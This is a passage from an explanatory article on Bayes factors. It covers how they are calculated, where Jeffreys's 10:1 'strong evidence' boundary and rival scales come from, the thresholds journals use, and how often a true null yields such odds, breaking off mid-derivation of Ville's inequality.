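# Bayes factors and the 10:1 threshold for strong evidence

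## What a Bayes factor is

A Bayes factor is the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. If the data are ten times as probable under the first, the Bayes factor is 10, which many researchers would call "strong evidence" for it. The idea belongs to Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as data arrive. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and astronomer, developed it into a working method in the 1930s as an alternative to ordinary significance tests. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if one hypothesis, the null, were true, whereas a Bayes factor compares two hypotheses and can favour either.

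### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Call the two hypotheses H1 and H0, where H0 is the null (usually the duller one: no effect, no difference, a fair coin), and call the data D. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H1 once the data are in:

P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) / P(D)

The vertical bar means "given". P(H1) is the prior probability, which is how probable H1 was before the data. P(D | H1) is the probability of the data if H1 is true. P(D) is the probability of the data whichever hypothesis is true, and it is usually the awkward part. But the same line holds for H0, with the same P(D) in it, so dividing one line by the other gets rid of it:

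P(H1 | D) / P(H0 | D) = [P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)]

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Odds are one probability divided by another. If one of the two hypotheses must be true, odds of 3:1 mean a probability of 3/4.

The Bayes factor is useful because it doesn't depend on the prior odds. Someone who thinks H1 very likely and someone who thinks it absurd start from different odds, but after seeing the data both multiply their odds by the same number. For this reason, Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, an influential introduction to the subject, treat that number as the evidence the data provide.

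BF10 is the Bayes factor with H1 in the numerator and the null in the denominator, and BF01 is its reciprocal, 1/BF10. Jeffreys used BF01 and called it K, so small values of his K are evidence against the null.

A Bayes factor of 10 means that H1 is ten times as probable as H0 only if the prior odds were even. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, written for astronomers who study the atmospheres of distant planets, Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025) read a Bayes factor of 75 as odds of 75:1, provided that the two models have equal prior probabilities and no third model is being considered.

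### Two simple hypotheses

The easiest case compares two simple hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that fix every parameter. Suppose a coin is either fair (H0) or weighted to land heads 75% of the time (H1), and ten flips give eight heads.

Under H0 each flip has probability 0.5, so the sequence has probability 0.5^10, about 0.00098. Under H1 it has probability 0.75^8 × 0.25^2, about 0.00626. Dividing gives BF10 = 6.4. Statisticians call the probability of the observed data under a fully specified hypothesis its likelihood, so here the Bayes factor is simply a likelihood ratio. (Ignoring the order of the flips multiplies both numbers by 45 and leaves the ratio alone.)

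A quicker way to calculate the Bayes factor is to multiply together 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for each head and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for each tail. Six heads in a row give 1.5^6 ≈ 11.4, which is above 10, and a tail after that reduces it to 5.7.

The same data and Bayes factor can give different probabilities that the coin is weighted, depending on where it came from. If a friend drew it at random from a bag holding one fair and one weighted coin, the prior odds are 1:1, the posterior odds are 6.4:1, and the probability that it is weighted is 86%. If it came from a shop till, and perhaps one weighted coin is in circulation for every hundred fair ones, the posterior odds are 0.064:1 and the probability is 6%.

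Bayes factors also measure only relative support, so they can strongly favour a hypothesis that fits the data poorly. Suppose the ten flips give one head. The Bayes factor is then 341 in favour of the fair coin, even though a fair coin gives exactly one head in ten flips only about 1% of the time. The obvious explanation is that the coin leans towards tails, which neither hypothesis allowed for.

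### Composite hypotheses and the marginal likelihood

In most real questions, the alternative hypothesis is less definite than a 75% heads rate. "The coin is biased" doesn't specify a heads rate, so it doesn't give a single probability for eight heads in ten. A hypothesis like this, which allows a range of values for some parameter, is called composite. To calculate the probability of the data, the analyst has to supply a prior over the parameter, which is a set of weights, adding up to one, for how plausible each value is if the hypothesis is true. The probability of the data is then the average of the likelihoods under those weights. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. Astronomers call it the evidence and write it Z.

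*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) illustrates this with a biased coin that has eleven possible heads rates, each with a weight of 1/11. If the rates are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the probability of eight heads in ten flips is 0.302 at a rate of 0.8, 0.233 at 0.7, 0.001 at 0.3, and zero at 0 and 1. The average over all eleven rates is 0.082. A fair coin gives 0.044, so the Bayes factor is 1.9, compared with 6.4 for the 75% hypothesis on the same flips. It is lower because the average includes six rates that make eight heads less likely than a fair coin does.

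Most parameters vary continuously, and then the weighted sum becomes an integral:

P(D | H1) = ∫ P(D | θ, H1) π(θ | H1) dθ

Here θ is the parameter, π is its prior density, and P(D | θ, H1) is the likelihood at that value of θ. Kass and Raftery note that the calculation integrates over θ rather than maximising over it. Plugging in the best-fitting heads rate, 0.8, would give a ratio of 6.9 in favour of the biased coin. With maximisation, the ratio could never favour a special case, such as the fair coin, over the more general hypothesis.

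*Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) distinguishes prior odds, which never enter the Bayes factor, from the prior over parameters, which enters whenever either hypothesis is composite. This prior must be proper, meaning that its weights add up to one. With an improper prior, such as equal weight on every number from minus infinity to infinity, the Bayes factor is not well defined.

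For coins, Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, spread the prior evenly over every heads rate from 0 to 1. The integral then has an exact answer, and for x heads and y tails, tested against a fair coin,

BF01 = (x + y + 1)! / (x! y!) × (1/2)^(x + y)

Eight heads and two tails give a Bayes factor of 0.48, or 2.1 to 1 in favour of bias. The first flip always gives exactly 1, because this alternative, like a fair coin, makes heads and tails equally likely on that flip. Five heads out of five give 3/16, or 5.3 to 1 for bias, which Jeffreys thought would interest a gambler but was hardly worth mentioning in a scientific paper. If every flip lands heads, the evidence for bias first passes 10 to 1 at the seventh flip.

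By contrast, a Bayes factor above 10 in favour of the fair coin takes about 160 flips, split evenly between heads and tails. Jeffreys considered this asymmetry general. When the null is true, the evidence for it grows only as the square root of the number of observations, whereas the evidence against a false null grows exponentially.

Scientists often want evidence for a null hypothesis. One example in Kass and Raftery concerns molecular biologists whose theory implied that a certain deficiency would be equally common in two lines of *E. coli*. They found nearly equal proportions, and a standard chi-squared test did not reject equality. But a significance test does not measure how strongly data support a null, so they couldn't tell how much evidence they had for equality.

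In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a genetics problem that combines these ideas. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) explains it in modern notation. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times out of 12, and in that case a seedling shows a new combination of the two traits (a "cross-over") half the time. If the genes share a chromosome, the cross-over rate can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and no value is much more likely than another. Haldane considered a family of 400 seedlings with 160 cross-overs.

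- Different chromosomes is a simple hypothesis, with a rate of exactly 0.5. It gives the data a probability of about 0.000013.
- Same chromosome is a composite hypothesis, with an even prior from 0 to 0.5. Its marginal likelihood is very nearly 2/401, or about 0.005.
- The Bayes factor is therefore about 386 in favour of the same chromosome. The prior odds were 1:11 against it, so the posterior odds are about 35:1, a probability of 97.2%.

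The integrals for coins and seedlings have exact answers, but most don't. The most direct alternative is to draw many parameter values from the prior, calculate the likelihood of each, and average. Kass and Raftery note that this is very inefficient when the data constrain the parameter much more tightly than the prior does, because nearly all the draws land where the likelihood is tiny and a few others dominate the average. Laplace's method instead replaces the peak of the integrand with a bell curve, whose area has a formula. Kass and Raftery's rough feeling is that using this method with fewer than 5 observations per parameter is worrying, and that more than 20 is usually enough. Many users now use software for the calculation, and *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) names JASP and the BayesFactor package for R as widely used.

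### Logarithmic scales

Bayes factors multiply, and they get very large or very small, so people often report their logarithms, which add. In the coin example with the 75% alternative, each head adds 0.18 to the base-ten logarithm and each tail subtracts 0.30.

Bayes factors are reported on several scales. Jeffreys graded evidence in powers of ten. Astronomers' fitting programs usually give natural logarithms. Kass and Raftery prefer twice the natural logarithm because it matches the scale of the ordinary likelihood ratio test. Alan Turing, breaking German codes in the Second World War, used decibans, which are tenths of a power of ten.

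| Bayes factor | log10 | ln | 2 ln | decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6.91 | 13.82 | 30 |

An unlabeled value of 4.6 could mean a Bayes factor of 10, 100, or, if it is a base-ten logarithm, about 40,000.

In a calculation typical of astronomy, Thorngren and colleagues fitted made-up data with two models, one with an overall slope and one without, and found natural-log marginal likelihoods of −60.34 and −68.15. The difference is 7.81, and e^7.81 gives a Bayes factor of 2,465 for the slope. Mistaking 7.81 for a base-10 logarithm would give a Bayes factor of 65 million.

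### What "objective Bayesian" means

Reporting a Bayes factor lets readers supply their own prior odds, but whoever calculates it has to choose the priors over parameters. On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so two people can use different priors, get different Bayes factors from the same data, and both be reasoning correctly. Objective Bayesians want analysts with the same data and model to get the same answer, so they choose priors by formal rules or look for results that hold whatever the prior is.

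Jeffreys was firmly on the objective side. In *Theory of Probability*, he defines a probability as the confidence that it is reasonable to have in a proposition given stated data. He attributes most disagreements to one person having information that the other lacks, or having made a mistake. To test whether two populations differ, Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, gave "no difference" and "a difference" a probability of one half each and spread each half evenly over the possibilities within that hypothesis. The halves, he wrote, were "simply the formal way of saying that we do not know". Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, credit his book with starting the objective school and note that it mentions prior beliefs but always derives its priors from the statistical model.

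Modern defenders tend to claim less. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, thinks a single coherent objective method for all of science is unattainable, and that the best one can hope for in most testing problems is a set of default priors that the community agrees to use. His case is largely practical. On one project with roughly 3,000 parameters, his team trained engineers to state their own priors, and different experts' priors almost never overlapped. Berger concedes that no analysis is objective, since the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of prior. Draper (2006), replying to Berger in *Coherence and calibration*, goes further and calls all Bayesian work inherently subjective.

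Everyone who adopts the conventional even prior, which treats all heads rates as equally likely if the coin is biased, gets a Bayes factor of 2.1 for eight heads in ten tosses. That agreement doesn't make the prior right. Hardly anyone believes that a biased coin from a till is as likely to have a heads rate near 3% as one near 55%.

### Where the method came from

Likelihood ratios for simple hypotheses go back at least to Johann Lambert in 1760, but according to Etz and Wagenmakers the Bayes factor grew out of a puzzle about scientific laws, which the philosopher C. D. Broad described in 1918. He considered a million apple trees, with every possible number of apple-bearing trees equally probable beforehand. He showed that after seeing 1,000 of the trees all bear apples, the probability that every tree does is still only about 0.1%. The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys answered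 him in papers published between 1919 and 1923, giving the general law its own lump of prior probability, which doesn't shrink as the population grows. In 1921 they also wrote down the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Haldane's *Primula* calculation then combined a lump of probability on one exact value with a smooth spread over the others, which statisticians now call a mixture prior. Jeffreys knew the paper, and Etz and Wagenmakers suspect that it prompted him to turn his general idea into the concrete tests he published in 1935 and 1936. He collected his tests in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, and there sorted Bayes factors into grades of evidence, with 10 as one of the boundaries. The name "Bayes factor" came later from I. J. Good, Turing's wartime assistant. Turing had called it just a "factor".

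## Where the 10:1 threshold comes from

### Jeffreys's grades

Jeffreys set out his grades in an appendix to *Theory of Probability*, where they introduce tables that let readers look up the Bayes factor for common tests without calculating it. The tables cover five values of K, his Bayes factor with the null hypothesis in the numerator: 1, 10^−1/2, 10^−1, 10^−3/2 and 10^−2. These values are also the boundaries between the grades. Written as BF10 they are 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and 100, so each step multiplies the Bayes factor by the square root of ten.

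Jeffreys graded a BF10 between 1 and 3.2 as evidence against the null, but "not worth more than a bare mention". He called the evidence substantial from 3.2 to 10, strong from 10 to 32, very strong from 32 to 100, and decisive beyond 100. He put all values below 1 in a single grade, "null hypothesis supported", so his scale doesn't separate weak from strong evidence for the null.

Jeffreys explained these boundaries with brief remarks about scientific practice, and no theorem sets them. He thought odds of about 3 to 1 were too weak to be much use in supporting a new discovery. At 10 to 1, he wrote, "we can have strong confidence that a result will survive future investigation". He treated 100 to 1 as the limit for rejecting the null unconditionally. So "strong" originally meant that Jeffreys, a working geophysicist, expected a finding to last. The appendix includes no count of how many findings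 did.

Jeffreys also compared his boundaries with the 5% and 1% points used in significance tests, which are values that the data would exceed only 5% or 1% of the time if the null were true. He wrote that users of these tests spoke of the 5% point much as he would speak of a Bayes factor of 3.2, and of the 1% point much as he would speak of 10. He found the two sets of boundaries fairly close together for moderate numbers of observations. In the coin test, for example, the 1% point is a chi-squared (a measure of how far the counts stray from what the null predicts) of 6.6 however many flips there are, while a Bayes factor of 10 needs a chi-squared of 6.5 with ten flips, 8.8 with a hundred and 11.1 with a thousand. The match also depends on the kind of test. When the question is whether a standard deviation has some suggested value, a Bayes factor of 10 corresponds to the 0.1% point instead.

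In his 1935 paper Jeffreys complained that significance tests drew the line at a "rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error", but his own thresholds are round numbers with no better derivation. The advantage of his scale is that odds of 10 to 1 mean the same thing in every problem, whatever the sample size. Robert and colleagues count this scaling of Bayes factors among the parts of the book that have lasted.

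Jeffreys did not want people to read the grades too precisely. "We do not need K with much accuracy," he wrote, because its only use is to grade how decisive the evidence is. He thought an error of a factor of 3, almost a whole grade, would seldom change what a scientist did next. He was willing to ignore corrections smaller than a factor of 2 because "decisions that depend on them will be highly doubtful in any case". Rounding alone can move a result several grades. A measurement reported as 5 ± 2, from 200 observations, might have been 4.5 ± 2.5, which supports the null, or 5.5 ± 1.5, which is very strong evidence against it.

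Chance can move a Bayes factor just as far. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) describes a simulated spectrum with one noisy line, and a Bayes factor that compares two models of the line's shape. Over many repeats, the Bayes factors fell in every category from "not worth a mention" to "decisive". The average weight of evidence corresponded to odds of about 33:1. Including a gently curving background in both models cut those odds by a factor of ten.

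### Other scales

Kass and Raftery reprinted Jeffreys's scale in 1995, merging his strong and very strong grades so that "strong" runs from 10 to 100. They also proposed their own scale, which uses twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor and has boundaries at 2, 6 and 10. "Strong" begins at 6 on this scale, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 20. They described it as a slight modification of Jeffreys's scale and defended it by saying that the categories seemed appropriate in their experience. They warned that such categories are "not a calibration of the Bayes factor", only a rough description of the standards scientists apply.

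Psychologists often use a version of Jeffreys' scale from a textbook by Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. According to StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale*, Lee and Wagenmakers rounded the boundaries of 3.2 and 32 to 3 and 30, and changed "substantial" to "moderate" because they thought the old word sounded too decisive. Many cosmologists use natural-log boundaries of 1, 2.5 and 5, which Roberto Trotta set out in a 2008 review.

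| Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers | Cosmology (natural log in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2: bare mention | 1 to 3: bare mention | 1 to 3: anecdotal | under 2.7 (1): inconclusive |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 20: positive | 3 to 10: moderate | 2.7 to 12 (1 to 2.5): weak |
| 10 to 32: strong | 20 to 150: strong | 10 to 30: strong | 12 to 150 (2.5 to 5): moderate |
| 32 to 100: very strong | over 150: very strong | 30 to 100: very strong | over 150 (5): strong |
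| over 100: decisive | | over 100: extreme | |

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) reports odds of at least 13:1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth. Whether those odds count as strong depends on the scale. They are strong on the scales of Jeffreys and of Lee and Wagenmakers, but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. On the scale cosmologists use, they are barely "moderate", a grade that begins at 12.2:1, and "strong" begins at about 150:1.

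Kipping describes 10:1 as the threshold "usually used" for strong evidence and cites Kass and Raftery. Their paper does list 10 in its table of Jeffreys's grades, but further down the same page they replace it with 20. By the standard they recommend, Kipping's result is positive rather than strong evidence, as is every value in the range he gives for it, 9.9 to 18.4.

Kipping's descriptions of odds just below 10 have also shifted. The previous date for the first life had given odds of 8.7:1, which he calls "tantalizing but not substantive", although 8.7 is "substantial" on Jeffreys's scale. Five years before, in his paper on the same question, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), he described odds of nine as a "relatively strong preference" for rapid life. The new date raised the odds from 8.7 to 13, which crosses the 10:1 threshold, but this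 is a factor of only 1.5, and Jeffreys advised his readers to ignore changes of that size.

Other papers cite Jeffreys directly. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), for example, describes a Bayes factor above 10, "as interpreted by Jeffreys", as strong to decisive evidence. This is a fair reading of his scale, but a very broad one, since it covers three of his grades.

At the other extreme, Imam and Patra (2025), in *Bayesian Analysis of the Neutron Star EoS and Model Comparison*, compared five models of the dense matter inside neutron stars and counted a natural-log Bayes factor above 1, or a Bayes factor above 2.7, as strong evidence. A Bayes factor of 2.7 is worth no more than a bare mention on Jeffreys's scale and is inconclusive on the cosmologists' scale. The rule could come from confusing natural and base-10 logarithms, because Jeffreys's strong grade begins at a base-10 logarithm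 of 1.

### Attempts to derive a scale

Dudbridge (2022) compared several of these scales in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* and noted that each author had appealed to personal experience. One was the statistician Steven Goodman, who wrote for doctors and called 10 "moderate" and 20 "strong". Another was Richard Royall, who at least tied his scale to something physical.

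Royall imagined drawing balls from an urn, putting each one back before drawing the next. Either all the balls are black, or half are black and half are white. Each black ball drawn doubles the odds that all of them are black. Royall judged three black balls in a row (8:1) to be fairly strong evidence and five in a row (32:1) to be strong. Similarly, if a coin that might have two heads lands heads four times in a row, the Bayes factor is 16 in favour of two heads, which is more than Kipping's 13. Four heads in a row may seem like weak evidence, partly because two-headed coins are rare.

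Dudbridge doubts that the urn example justifies a threshold. There is no reason for the urn to hold two colours or for the rival hypothesis to be an even split, and a single white ball cancels all the evidence for an all-black urn. In any case, Royall still had to decide how many black balls counted as "strong" evidence.

Dudbridge's own proposal starts from how evidence changes belief. A given Bayes factor always adds the same amount to the log odds, but not to the probability. A Bayes factor of 10 takes someone from 50% to 91%, and takes someone else from 99% to only 99.9%. If p is the probability and l is the natural log of the odds, then

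p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

and the slope of this S-shaped curve, p(1 − p), measures how much a little more evidence changes the probability. Plotted against l, the slope is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at p = 0.5.

Dudbridge calls a belief weaker if evidence moves it easily and stronger if evidence doesn't. He puts the boundary where the bell curve falls most steeply, at its inflection point (one standard deviation from the middle on a normal curve). There the probability is 0.789 and the odds are 2 + √3, or 3.73 to 1. Weaker belief therefore runs from 50% to 78.9%, and stronger belief is anything above that. By symmetry, weaker disbelief runs from 21.1% to 50%.

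One unit of evidence is the smallest Bayes factor that will turn any weaker belief into a stronger one. It is 3.73, the Bayes factor that someone who starts barely above 50% needs. Two units (3.73 squared, or 13.9) will turn any weaker disbelief into a stronger belief. Three units are 52 and four are 194. Dudbridge suggests 4, 15, 50 and 200 as rules of thumb, but would rather report the number of units than use adjectives.

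This does not justify 10. A Bayes factor of 10 is 1.75 units, which has no special place on the scale, and Kipping's 13 is just short of two units. Jeffreys's lowest boundary, 3.2, fits best because it is close to one unit. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023), in which Dudbridge applies the unit to standard tests, also supports this match. With the paper's Bayes factors, which take their prior from the data, one unit corresponds to p-values between 0.027 and 0.052, depending on the test. A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null is true. One unit is therefore near the traditional 5% level, which is also roughly where Jeffreys had placed 3.2.

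The derivation also depends on a choice of where to divide weaker from stronger belief. The steepest point of the bell curve is reasonable, but so is the point where evidence has half its maximum effect, which would make the unit 5.8. The point where the effect has dropped to a third of its maximum would make it 9.9, so someone who wanted to derive 10 could pick the fraction that gives it. Dudbridge concedes that the threshold is soft and that "weaker" and "stronger" remain subjective. His more useful conclusion may be that Bayes factors within a factor of 4 of each other, such as 8.7:1 and 13:1, represent a similar level of evidence.

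### Thresholds that journals and researchers use as rules

When a Bayes factor threshold determines what researchers must do, it is usually 6. This threshold appears in rules for Registered Reports, a format in which, before anyone collects data, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish it. The plan must say when data collection will stop. BMC Biology's *Registered reports* guidelines ask authors who use Bayes factors to guarantee that they will keep collecting data until the Bayes factor is at least 6 in favour of one hypothesis or the other. Authors with limited resources may set a maximum sample size instead.

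Springer's *Registered report guidelines* for its Discover journals and the publisher MDPI's *Registered Reports* guidelines contain the same paragraph almost word for word. The 10:1 threshold seems to have spread with a template, perhaps with little separate thought at each journal.

PCI RR, a service that reviews Registered Reports for 35 participating journals, lists each journal's requirements. Many set no minimum Bayes factor, but *Cortex* and *Brain and Neuroscience Advances* both ask for one above 6. For ordinary significance tests, *Cortex* wants a 2% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the effect, while *Brain and Neuroscience Advances* accepts 5% and 80%. Since both journals chose 6 despite this difference, probably neither worked out which Bayes factor matched its significance level.

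No scale in the table has a boundary at 6. Jeffreys would have called a Bayes factor of 6 substantial, and a cosmologist would call it weak. But a stopping rule, unlike a verbal label, has to be reachable with a feasible number of observations, which is hardest when the null is true. In Jeffreys's coin test, a Bayes factor of 6 in favour of a fair coin takes about 56 evenly split flips, compared with about 160 for a Bayes factor of 10. When Aczel et al. (2018) recalculated nonsignificant findings from published psychology experiments as Bayes factors, fewer than 5% gave strong evidence for the null (BF01 above 10).

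In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, the political scientists López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) propose a stricter rule for process tracing, in which a researcher tests explanations of a single case, such as the collapse of a democracy, against interviews and documents. They count how many observations favour each explanation and calculate two Bayes factors. The first treats all the proportions that an explanation allows as equally likely and has to reach 20. The second gives the rival explanation the proportion that suits it best and only has to exceed 1.

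In López and colleagues' running example, nine observations out of twelve favour the researcher's explanation. The two Bayes factors are 20.7 and 2.7, so the explanation passes. With eight out of twelve, the first would be 6.5, which meets the *Cortex* threshold but is well below their threshold of 20. They link 20 to a 5% probability, and with even prior odds a Bayes factor of 20 does leave the rival explanation with a probability just under 5%. Their threshold thus restates the old significance level in Bayesian terms, much as Jeffreys compared 10 with the 1% point.

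### Why fields disagree

The thresholds for "strong" evidence probably differ partly because each group seems to have picked a convenient point on the logarithmic scale it already used. Ten has a base-ten logarithm of 1, Kass and Raftery's 20 is approximately e^3, and the cosmologists' 150 is approximately e^5. The groups therefore disagree less than the gaps between 10, 20 and 150 suggest.

Cosmologists may also have a practical reason for a high bar. If a slightly more flexible background can reduce the odds for a spectral line from 33:1 to about 3:1, then evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 could easily disappear when someone else analyses the same data. A threshold of 150 allows for such drops. Dudbridge raises the related concern that most of the verbal scales date from before scientists had very large datasets, so evidence that seemed strong then may not seem strong now.

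Dudbridge reports a rule of thumb that doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests without verbal labels for the strength of evidence. Likelihood ratios of 2, 5 and 10 raise the probability of disease by about 15, 30 and 45 percentage points, respectively. The rule works only for patients whose starting probability is neither very low nor very high.

How strong the evidence needs to be also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kass and Raftery cite the forensic scientist Ian Evett's argument that, for forensic evidence alone to be conclusive in a criminal trial, the odds of guilt should be at least 1,000:1. Jeffreys called 100:1 "decisive", but a wrongful conviction is usually much harder to undo than a scientist's wrong rejection of a null hypothesis.

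Evett's figure is for posterior odds, which differ from the Bayes factor unless the prior odds are 1:1. This difference explains some of the largest thresholds. Jeffreys wrote his grades for what he called the standard case, in which the null and the alternative are equally probable beforehand, and his "strong confidence" at 10 depends on that. In Haldane's *Primula* problem, the prior odds that two genes share a chromosome were 1:11, so a Bayes factor of 10 would have given posterior odds of only 10:11. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, so the prior odds for two human genes are lower still, at roughly 1:20. Human geneticists have traditionally asked for odds of 1,000:1 from the data to accept that two genes are linked. That gives posterior odds of about 50:1, whereas a Bayes factor of 10 would give only 1:2.

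## What odds of 10:1 imply about being wrong

### From a Bayes factor to a probability

Suppose a drawer holds ten-sided dice, some fair and the rest loaded so that they always land on 7. Someone takes a die at random, rolls it once and gets a 7. A loaded die always lands on 7 and a fair die does so one time in ten, so the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of the die being loaded.

The probability that the die is loaded depends on the other dice in the drawer. The table shows the expected results of rolling every die in the drawer once.

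| Dice in the drawer | Prior odds of "loaded" | 7s from loaded dice | 7s from fair dice | Chance that a die showing 7 is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 loaded, 10 fair | 1:1 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 loaded, 100 fair | 1:10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 loaded, 1,000 fair | 1:100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

In every row the posterior odds are ten times the prior odds, so evidence that Jeffreys called strong can leave a hypothesis probable, as likely as not, or improbable. Jeffreys had the first row in mind. With Kipping's 13:1 in place of 10:1, the three probabilities would be 93%, 57% and 12%.

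Even a 91% probability is less certain than the word "strong" might suggest. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (2016), Etz and Vandekerckhove use 10 as their cutoff for strong evidence, and explain that a Bayes factor of 10 would make a neutral reader willing to bet up to ten cents to win one cent. They call a Bayes factor of 3 weak because it leaves a neutral reader with a one-in-four chance of being wrong. After a Bayes factor of 3, a sceptic who started at 10:1 against the hypothesis would still give it only a 23% chance.

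### When the odds are good enough to act on

Whether 91% is enough depends on what happens if the hypothesis is false. Charles Jenkins makes this point in *Using evidence to make decisions* when he asks when "decisive" evidence is decisive, and contrasts betting a dollar with committing the D-Day landing forces.

Suppose that acting on H1 brings a gain G if H1 is true and a loss L if it is false, and that doing nothing brings neither. If P is the posterior probability of H1, the expected benefit of acting is

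P × G − (1 − P) × L

Acting has a positive expected value when the posterior odds, P/(1 − P), exceed L/G, the ratio of the loss to the gain. Since G is also what a person forgoes by failing to act on a true hypothesis, L/G compares the loss from wrongly acting with the loss from wrongly holding back.

The Bayes factor needed is therefore L/G divided by the prior odds:

- If both mistakes cost the same and the prior odds are even, any Bayes factor above 1 is enough.
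- If wrongly acting costs ten times as much and the prior odds are even, the Bayes factor has to exceed 10.
- If wrongly acting costs ten times as much and the prior odds are 1:10, it has to exceed 100.
- If wrongly acting costs a tenth as much and the prior odds are 1:10, anything above 1 is enough again.

So a threshold of 10 is right for some combinations of stakes and prior odds but wrong for most others. An astronomer deciding whether to spend one more night observing a promising star should probably go ahead on much weaker evidence, because wasting a night is much less serious than missing a discovery. Evett's 1,000:1 threshold for criminal trials, by contrast, implies that convicting an innocent person is about a thousand times as bad as letting a guilty one go.

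Jenkins tried loss-to-gain ratios of 1/10, 1 and 10 with prior odds of 1:10. Jeffreys's grades were useful for separating good decisions from bad ones when the loss was ten times the gain, but much less useful when the gain was larger than the loss.

Costs can also set the threshold for ending an experiment. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) deals with experiments in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. For many simple cost functions, the best stopping rule is close to a Bayes factor threshold whose value depends on the costs.

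An author who reports only "strong evidence", without the Bayes factor, has in effect chosen the prior odds and losses for the reader.

### How often a true null gives 10:1

Traditional significance testing is based on how often chance would produce a given result if the null were true. Under a true null, a Bayes factor of 10 or more against the null will occur at most one time in ten, and the proof takes two steps.

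First, the average value of BF10 when the null is true is 1. To see this, list every data set that could occur. Under the null, each one turns up with probability P(D | H0) and gives a Bayes factor of P(D | H1)/P(D | H0). The average is therefore

Σ P(D | H0) × [P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)] = Σ P(D | H1) = 1

The null's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the total probability of all possible data under H1, which has to be 1. (If H1 allows data that are impossible under the null, the average is below 1, which only helps.)

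The second step is Markov's inequality. A Bayes factor is never negative. If it were 10 or more in over a tenth of cases, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. So

P(BF10 ≥ 10 | H0) ≤ 1/10

and the same argument gives 1/k for any threshold k.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) give this argument for any simple null in *E-values as statistical evidence*. They study e-values, a broader family of measures that are never negative and have an average of at most 1 when the null is true. A Bayes factor against a simple null is an e-value if its prior is proper and the analyst chooses that prior before seeing the data.

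The dice example reaches the limit exactly, because a fair die shows a 7 one time in ten. Most tests stay well below it. One example is ten flips of the earlier coin, which is either fair or weighted 75% towards heads. The Bayes factor reaches 10 only with nine or ten heads, which a fair coin produces 1.1% of the time and the weighted coin 24% of the time. A researcher who requires 10:1 would therefore rarely mistake a fair coin for the weighted one, but would miss the weighted coin about three times in four.

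The bound is also loose when someone uses it in reverse. A worked example in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) has a trial with an ordinary p-value of 0.034 and a Bayes factor of 2.19. The Bayes factor alone implies only that a true null would give a result this strong at most 1/2.19, or 46%, of the time.

A more useful fact for judging a finding is that a study is at least ten times as likely to reach a Bayes factor of 10 when H1 is true as when the null is true. Each data set that passes this threshold is at least ten times as probable under H1 as under the null, so the total probability of all such data sets is too. For the coin, the probabilities of passing are 24% and 1.1%, a ratio of about 23.

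### Looking at the data as they arrive

An experimenter who calculates a p-value after every observation and stops once it drops below 0.05 will eventually reach that threshold even if the null is true. But if a simple null is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however many times the experimenter looks. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.

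Chugg and his co-authors explain it as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the null were true. The gambler's money then behaves like the running Bayes factor. With the weighted coin, each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail halves it. If the coin is actually fair, heads and tails are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, and the expected amount of money stays the same after each flip.

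No rule for quitting can make a series of fair bets profitable on average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states this as the optional stopping theorem, which holds here for every quitting rule because the gambler's money can't go below zero. A gambler who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $10 therefore ends with at most $1 on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance of reaching $10 is at most one in ten.

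De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, worked out where the slack in Ville's inequality comes from. One source is overshoot, because the Bayes factor usually jumps past 10 instead of landing on it. Another is runs that end with the Bayes factor below 10 but above zero.

For a fair coin tested against the weighted one, flips that go on forever drive the Bayes factor towards zero unless it reaches 10 first, which leaves only the overshoot:

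1 = (chance of ever reaching 10) × (10 + average overshoot)

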